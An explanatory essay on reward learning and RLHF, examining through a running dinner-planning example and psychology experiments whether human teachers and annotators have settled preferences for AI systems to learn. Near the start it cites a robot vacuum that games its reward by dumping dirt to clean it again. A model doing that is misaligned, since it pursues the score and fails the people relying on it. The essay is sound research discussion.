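# Teaching AI systems when the human teacher does not fully know their own objective

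## What does reward learning assume the teacher knows?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers what to aim for from a person's behaviour or feedback. Alternatively, a programmer can write a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome or action, and have the system maximise that score. Handwritten reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Anyone watching would see that this is not what the robot is for, and reward learning tries to bring that kind of judgement into training.

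Suppose Ruth, the teacher, is teaching an AI assistant, the learner, to plan her household's dinners. She can cook while it records what she makes, choose between two menus, or correct its shopping list. The standard methods treat all three as evidence about a reward function R that Ruth already has and the assistant lacks. Most of the theory assumes that she has such a function, though she may not.

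### Demonstrations and comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Many reward functions are compatible with any given behaviour, and the learner narrows them down by assuming that the demonstrator did the best thing available. If Ruth makes lentil stew on Monday, the learner infers that no other dinner she could have made that evening would have scored higher. That inference may well be wrong if she made the stew because she has never cooked anything else.

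Demonstrations are also no help where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices while training the system to score well on it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious formula for the reward.

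Developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train the model on written example answers. Then they ask human annotators which of two responses to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before this step.

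### The formula for a teacher who slips

To get from choices back to R, the learner needs a rule for how R produces choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability that a person picks option a is

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b)), with the sum running over all the available options b.

The number β stands for how reliably the person picks what scores well. With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

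P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B)))).

If stew is worth 2 to Ruth and pizza 1, she picks stew 73% of the time when β = 1, 95% when β = 3, and 50% when β = 0. From 73 stews in 100 answers, the learner infers that β times the difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. The learner can recover only the difference, so rewards of 102 and 101 would fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. This lowers Ruth's 73% to 71% and caps how often she picks the better dinner at 95%, however much better it is.

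The same formula applies to more than choices from a menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that researchers can also use it to interpret demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, provided they specify what the person could have done instead. When Ruth cancels a grocery order, for example, the learner should take into account that she could have let it go through. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the modest-looking premise that the person on average gets within some margin ε of the best available reward and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. They warn that the learner may be wrong about which options the person had in mind.

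All of that flexibility concerns how well Ruth acts on R and what she was choosing between, and none of it covers the case where she has no R. The closest setting is β = 0, which makes her choose uniformly at random, but people without a preference don't usually choose that way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in practice. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't specify when the approximation fails.

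### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a different complaint about IRL. They argued that a person who knows a learner is watching should teach rather than simply act well. Making coffee efficiently, for example, is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is. They proposed a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of a set of world states s, a set of human actions a_H, a set of robot actions a_R, probabilities for how each pair of actions changes the state, a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share, a starting distribution over s and θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

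The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. The definition describes θ as "static" and "only observed by" the human, though the human and the robot both know how likely each value was. Both players see the state and each other's actions throughout the game, and both try to maximise the same reward.

Their worked example shows how much the human does with that knowledge. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1.00, so somebody acting only for immediate reward makes two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, for a total value of 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total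 is 51. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

So a good teacher in this game has to tell 0.44 from 0.49 in their own preferences. A person who can only guess at θ could still play, but the robot would learn the guess rather than θ. Machine teaching, which looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach a known target to a known learner, also assumes this self-knowledge.

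The assumption also makes the problem easier to solve. Because θ is the human's only private information, and the human knows all of it from the start, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the two-player game to a single-agent planning problem, which is exponentially easier than the general case. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, achieved a further exponential reduction in computation because the human is "a full information agent". A human who keeps learning about θ from private experience has a growing private history, so neither shortcut applies directly.

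Recent work has made the games much bigger, but the human still knows the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goal houses. Every correct block earns +1 and every wrong one −1. With a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions. This is a strong result about helping someone who can see the goal house, but Ruth may not have such a clear picture of what she wants.

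*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) also assumes that the human knows the goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes. Placing the next block at the side is the only right move for the shape the person wants, but it is one of two right moves for the other shape. If the robot treats the person as an expert working alone, seeing the side placement can raise its belief in the true shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to be teaching becomes certain of the right shape after a single block, in the limit of a perfectly rational person. This is an improvement for a person who has decided on a shape, but the robot would be equally certain if the person had put the block there just to see how it looked.

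### Five ways to fall short

Ruth may have a preference she has not discovered yet. She has never eaten Ethiopian food, and a few meals would make it her favourite, but until then neither her cooking nor her answers will reveal this. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of somebody who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers while a recommendation system observes. In one of their models, the person's estimate of the reward converges on the true reward. A chapter of Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise considers a person who does not know at first which of several options is best. Both works drop the assumption that the teacher knows the objective, but they still assume there is a fixed true reward for the teacher to find.

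A more familiar problem is that the teacher's answers vary. She prefers stew to pizza on Tuesday and pizza to stew on Friday, though nothing has changed. The formulas above account for this through β, as long as the errors are random. When there are many teachers, Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model treats them all as sharing one preference, and some researchers have responded by giving each teacher a separate β.

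On some questions, Ruth has no view until the assistant asks. If it asks whether she would rather her vegetables came from one farm or from several, she will answer, perhaps according to which option came first. Psychologists call this preference construction. Christiano and colleagues let contractors say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data, but this only helps with people who notice that they have no view. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to assistance games, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Ruth may lack a preference even without incommensurable values, simply because she has never thought about farms.

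Preferences also change. If Ruth gives up meat in March, her February answers are out of date, even though they were honest and correct when she gave them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting θ take a new value in every round. The human still observes each new value, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that serves chillies until Ruth acquires a taste for them. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

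The assistant may also face situations that Ruth never considered. She taught it on weekday dinners for four, and now she wants it to arrange food for sixty people after her father's funeral. She may have firm views about that once somebody asks her, but nobody has, and the fitted reward function will score funeral menus anyway. The assistant can also create such situations itself. *The Specification Trap* argues that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment may stop applying once the system has changed that environment. If Ruth used to choose vegetables by what looked good at the market, and the assistant now does all the shopping, her old choices may be a poor guide to what it should buy.

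### Why more answers are not always the remedy

Suppose the assistant has asked "stew or pizza?" on 100 evenings, and Ruth has said stew 73 times. With β set to 1, a Bradley-Terry fit estimates that stew's reward is about 1.0 higher than pizza's, with a standard error of 0.23. If her answers come from a stable preference plus random slips, asking more often makes the estimate more precise. After 10,000 answers at the same split, the standard error is 0.02. Liu and colleagues review the theorems that guarantee this kind of convergence when the model is right.

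If the assistant asks the farm question instead of the dinner question, Ruth has no view and tends to pick whatever is at the top of the screen. "One farm" is always at the top, and it wins 73 times. The fit is the same and the error shrinks in the same way, but the assistant has precisely measured the effect of screen position. Shuffling the options would expose the problem by pulling the split towards 50:50. The model would then treat Ruth as indifferent, which is not quite right, because an indifferent person has weighed the two options and is happy with both, whereas Ruth might care a good deal once she had thought about it.

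Or suppose Ruth said stew on the first 73 evenings and pizza on the last 27. The fit ignores order, so it is again about 1.0, and the assistant keeps serving stew she no longer wants. Giving recent answers more weight would help here, but it would throw away good data if she were merely inconsistent.

Ruth could also have given the same answers if she had eaten only bad pizza until the seventy-fourth evening. In that case the assistant would have done better to serve her a good one in the first week, since she could not have told it something she did not know. It can also disregard her earlier answers, because she was mistaken about what she would enjoy. If her taste really changed, the earlier answers were not mistakes, and somebody has to decide how much they still count. The assistant would learn very little about the funeral from another thousand weekday dinners. It would have to recognize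 that the funeral was outside what Ruth had taught it, and ask her.

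## Do people have settled preferences to report?

If Ruth already knows how much she likes stew and pizza, it shouldn't matter how the assistant asks her. Whether she picks one or says how much she would pay for each, she should favor the same dinner. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance. Reward learning depends on it because the formulas treat every kind of answer as evidence about the same R. Experiments since the late 1960s have found that people often violate it.

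### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. Each pair had a fairly safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

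In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) reversed at every opportunity: whenever they had chosen the safe bet, they later asked for more money for the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare. The published proportions give these rates for all three experiments:

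| Experiment | People analysed | Task | After choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

These reversals do not fit the model of random slips that Lichtenstein and Slovic tested. In that model, people have one true preference, the same in both tasks, and sometimes make a mistake in either. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet. To fit the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. At the closest possible value, p = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

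The rest of the data don't fit the idea that people chose more or less at random and only their prices reflected what they wanted. Participants rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and 65% of them never used the "slight" rating. The ratings were just as high when participants went on to reverse their preference. In the second experiment, choices also depended heavily on how much each bet could lose, which had no such effect on prices. The size of the possible win affected prices but not choices.

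Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when they compare two bets. One participant said his valuation of a long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

The third experiment was meant to help people answer carefully. Fourteen students went through all the choices and prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played for money on a roulette wheel. Six of them still reversed every time they could, and another five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who chose the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, though 400 was the most it could pay. His prices for the long shot were 500, 650 and 550.

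With those final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be back where he started but 150 points poorer, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Economists call this a money pump. The researchers interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

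### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic's 1995 review of this research, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than looking them up. It illustrates this with a joke about a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," while two other umpires think they call pitches as they are or as they see them.

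The review also has more ordinary examples than bets with odd payoffs. Researchers asked one group to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, whereas filling in a number makes them think about trade-offs.

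Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, whose 1990 experiment the review describes, found that overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of reversals. "Overpricing" here only means pricing a bet above the amount of cash one would choose over it. Slovic points out that calling the price too high doesn't make the choice the true preference. Likewise, if Ruth chooses the healthier menu but gives the other one a higher score out of ten, the assistant has no neutral third measure to decide between them.

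### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that Ruth's answers would be more reassuring if they all agreed with one another. In the study, 55 MBA students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might commit them to a real purchase.

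Students whose numbers were in the top fifth of the class offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The pattern held for every product. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

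They may have been guessing at the quality of things they hadn't tried, so the next experiment used an unpleasant noise, which 132 people heard for 30 seconds before pricing it. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. Those who had heard the higher figure asked for 60 cents on average, against 40 cents for the others. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

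Ariely and colleagues explain this with the idea of a precedent. Suppose Ruth would find anything from $10 to $30 acceptable for a small weekly box of vegetables. The assistant asks whether she would pay $14, and she says yes. She then prices the small, medium and large boxes at $15, $20 and $25. If the assistant had started at $28, she might have said $28, $37 and $47. Both lists rise with the size of the box, so either would pass a consistency check. Ruth would give consistent answers if she were consulting a fixed preference, but also if she were only remembering her earlier answers and avoiding contradicting them. Her consistency is therefore evidence that her answers are related to one another, but it doesn't show whether the first one reported a preference she already had.

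An arbitrary amount added to every reward would cancel out in reward learning, but the anchors also changed the differences between bids. In a version with auctions, lengthening the noise from 10 to 60 seconds raised the average bid from 24 to 67 cents in the groups that started from a low figure, and from 47 cents to $2.11 in those that started from a high one. An assistant that learned from these bids would infer that people in the high-figure groups minded the extra noise almost four times as much.

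In another of the experiments, the anchor had no detectable effect on how participants ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Perhaps these people did have preferences about noise and lacked only an exchange rate between noise and money, which would be good news for methods that ask for comparisons. But an anchor also affected choices that didn't involve money. When 59 people traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, also reports three studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

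### Answering without an opinion

Survey researchers have long worried about people who answer questions they have never thought about, unlike people who price a noise after hearing it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say AI developers should check their training data for such answers, and trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse published an analysis of a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

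Converse found that people's first and second answers predicted their third about equally well. If people had changed their minds, the second answer should have predicted the third better, since it was more recent. The only plausible explanation was that some people had a firm view and others answered more or less at random. Later writers call the random answers non-attitudes. This explanation fitted one question almost perfectly, which was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Fewer than a fifth of the public seemed to have a firm view on it.

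Non-attitudes are hard to filter out because people who answer at random sometimes give the same answer every time. Suppose 30% of people hold a firm view on a two-sided question and the other 70% flip coins. Then 65% will give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. If the researcher asks three times and keeps only the people who never changed their answer, the remaining group includes the firm 30% and a quarter of the coin flippers (17.5%), or 47.5% of the original sample. More than a third of that group has no opinion.

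Converse found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the questions about it. This was his reply to the objection that badly written questions had obscured real opinions, since the same questions worked for people who had something to report. Loyalty to a political party was also far more stable than any policy view. Political scientists still argue about how pessimistic a conclusion to draw from this, and some hold that many more citizens than Converse thought use general values to reach reasonable positions.

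Coin flippers favour neither side, but the shoppers described in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, did favour one. Posing as consumer researchers, the two psychologists asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, so position swayed them as it swayed Ruth on the farm question.

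### Reasons people cannot see

When the researchers asked the shoppers why they had chosen that pair, none mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually all of them said no. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar effect with 378 people and four different nightgowns. They came across it by accident, after failing to influence people with smells.

In a more controlled experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising the pairs raised the share of intended answers in a later word-association task from 10% to 20%. For example, it made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as the reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third accepted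 that they probably had.

These experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. "My mother uses Tide" and the word pairs may both have been real causes.

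Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Participants were then handed the photograph they had picked and explained their choice, but on three of the fifteen trials the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Wu (2026), who repeats the trick with people comparing AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants in the face study noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

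Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, the reasons people gave for swapped faces were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as their reasons for real choices. Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants were just being polite and were too embarrassed to point out that something odd had happened. In a further study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom swapped abstract patterns as well as faces, and people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without starting a research programme.

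Choice blindness is weaker evidence against settled preferences than it first appears. Somebody could have a slight but real preference for one stranger's face and forget within seconds which face it was. If this fully explained the results, people should notice more swaps when they care about the answer, and they do. Wu reports that participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals in studies of moral and political attitudes. But they still missed at least half, on questions where people might expect to know their own views. In later experiments that Wu cites, face swaps also influenced people's subsequent choices, and secretly reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

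Two 2025 papers dispute the broader claim that people don't know how they decide. The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* argues that the stocking shoppers were ignorant of a cause of their decision, which is different from being unable to observe themselves deciding. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues report five studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, as people do when choosing a home or a film, and then said how they thought they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer the process from the choices and compared it with the reports. Participants described their own process more accurately than informed observers did, and the researchers conclude that people often know how they made such choices. This seems compatible with the stocking result, because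 the four pairs were identical except for their position and gave shoppers nothing else to deliberate about, unlike a choice between homes that differ in rent and distance.

For Ruth's assistant, a wrong reason and a missing preference are different problems. Ruth might love lentil stew but be mistaken about why. Her mistake does no harm if the assistant only has to decide whether to make stew again, but it does harm if the assistant asks why she likes it, hears that it's healthy, and starts serving steamed kale.

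### Do people discover what they want?

Economists had more at stake than psychologists, since their theories assume that people choose what they most prefer. As Slovic recounts, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible problems with the betting experiments, including that psychologists had run them. They then controlled for these with stronger incentives, an option to express indifference, and economists in charge. The reversals persisted, as they did when other economists raised the stakes, put the cash on the desk in front of participants, or let them trade bets in a market. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already replicated the reversals in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet in one pair put a higher price on the long shot.

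Two later experiments, by Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994), finally eliminated the reversals. Both used market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. On this view, reversals are mistakes caused by inexperience, and the psychologists had mostly studied inexperienced people.

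The anchoring results have also proved less robust than the betting ones. In 2012, the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects with common consumer goods and none with lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reran the annoying-noise experiment and found a weaker effect than the original. The keyboard's jump from $16 to $56 may therefore not be typical of the effect's size.

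Even so, the disappearance of reversals does not quite prove that people discovered preferences they already had. A person who loses money whenever her prices contradict her choices will learn to make them consistent, but she can do that by changing either one. If she had a preference all along, where she ends up should not depend on where she started. Ariely and colleagues came close to testing this with their auctions, in which 53 students in groups of six to eight bid to listen to the noise. Bids drew closer together within each group over nine rounds, but the gaps between groups with different anchors did not close, so the market had produced agreement around an arbitrary number. A defender of Plott could fairly answer that everyone in a given auction had seen the same anchor, and that the auction did not penalise inconsistency in the way that had worked for the bets.

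Schrater, a psychologist, takes a position somewhere in between. In this theory, people rationally infer their own preferences from the offers they encounter, and the model reproduces both normal and anomalous demand curves. An anchor would then be evidence, though poor evidence. Another experiment by Ariely and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. They offered 44 students 10, 50 and 90 cents to listen to three different noises, some in that order and some in reverse. By the third noise, all the students had seen the same three offers, so they should have asked for about the same price. Instead, those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

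### Familiar goods and unfamiliar questions

Familiarity with something does not guarantee a settled preference about it. The MBA students knew what chocolate was, and the people who priced the noise had just heard it, but they had little practice in pricing such things and finding out whether the price was a mistake. In the experiments that removed preference reversals, people faced the same kind of question repeatedly and lost money when they contradicted themselves.

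Ruth's choice between stew and pizza comes fairly close to those conditions. She has eaten both many times, and if she answers carelessly she may have to eat the dinner she likes less. Her scores out of 100 for each dinner are less reliable, because the first may set the level for all the others, although her ranking of the dinners may still be sound. She has no experience to draw on for the farm question, and her answer has no consequences. She cares a great deal about the funeral, but it resembles the important, complex and unfamiliar decisions, such as surgery or a career, for which Slovic most expects people to build their preferences as they go.

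Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements about AI answers probably do reflect stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Someone choosing between two answers by coin flip has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer three times, and people whose first price came from their social security number can go on to give prices that are consistent with one another. Ruth is less likely to pass by luck or memory if the assistant varies the opening question, waits long enough for her to forget what she said, and then checks whether she eats what she claimed to want.

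## How reliably do annotators know their own judgements?

Most of the people in the previous section judged bets, noises and photographs, whereas annotators judge AI answers. Some of those judgements are easy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people scored language models' replies. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was, and preferred the reply that named Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that named Jacob Zuma. That person would presumably choose the same reply a week later. It is less clear that an annotator would repeat their judgement of whether a reply about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive.

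### The same person, asked again

Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Perhaps 70 of them would always choose A and the other 30 would always choose B, or perhaps nobody is sure and each person has a 70% chance of choosing A each time they are asked. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same people again. In the first case everyone would repeat their answer, and in the second only about 58% would (0.7² + 0.3²).

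Researchers seldom report this measure, called intra-annotator agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported it. Many of the others had no use for it, but cost hardly justifies leaving it out of the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic check would add about $250 to a $5,000 annotation job.

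Abercrombie and colleagues also had sixteen people label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. They judged, for example, whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. They gave the same label both times in 74% of cases, while different people agreed with each other in 67%. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. But two earlier studies found that people agree with themselves less as the gap between sessions grows, so checks within a single session may partly measure memory.

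Comparisons of AI answers have produced a similar figure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had personal details about them when it wrote one reply but not the other. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%). They were more consistent when they had originally called a reply "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance, and some people may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. Because the participants had asked the questions themselves, a lack of interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the changes.

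People are more consistent in some judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, although different annotators agreed only modestly. Similarity ratings may be easier to repeat because annotators can judge whether two texts are alike without deciding what they want.

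A low score on a repeat test can have several explanations. On the offensive-language task, which had only two labels, people agreed with themselves 74% of the time. They would score about that if they had firm views on half the posts and chose randomly on the rest, or if they had a view on every post but chose the wrong label 15% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate matters of opinion from ambiguous texts by measuring how often people agreed with themselves and with each other, since people with different opinions should at least agree with themselves. To check this, two researchers sorted the texts by hand. Their classifications had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement, and they often disagreed about how to classify the texts.

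Annotators may also change their labels because they have learned something. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave the same texts before and after a long job identifying techniques of social influence, to study how their competence develops. If they have become better at spotting the techniques, a developer should prefer the later labels to an average of the two. A change can also be confined to one part of a judgement. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert chose much the same segments but labelled them differently. The study covers only one reader, but a single agreement score would not have shown that the change was mainly in the labels.

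### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and try to say what lies behind each inconsistent answer. They distinguish four types, and applied them to 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart:

| Type | What it means | One person's scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because somebody asked | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
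| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
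| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection | Use it for training | 1 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so people with settled preferences would rarely appear among them. The results therefore don't show that 57% of all annotators' answers are non-attitudes, or that only one in 44 is genuine. The researchers also couldn't see what anyone was thinking, and they classified the cases partly by asking whether a person could plausibly have a preference about that sort of content. That method made it almost certain that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries would be classified as non-attitudes, as they were. But someone whose opinion of a greeting hasn't changed might score it 100 one day because nothing is wrong with it, and 50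 another day because it is nothing special.

The 44 cases came from a broader search for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, using software that turns sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

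Both counts include differences that a careful annotator might well have intended. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies as well as identical prompts, so in the other 71 people may have been reacting to differences between the replies. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs. That rate barely changes as the matching gets stricter, which suggests that many of these pairs are different replies to the same prompt.

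The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for a graphic account of its injuries and decline. The published breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person had correctly given the worse prompt a much higher score.

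A better figure is 78 of 673, or 12%. In 47 of these cases, someone's scores differed by more than 30 points for two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other 31 cases, someone scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

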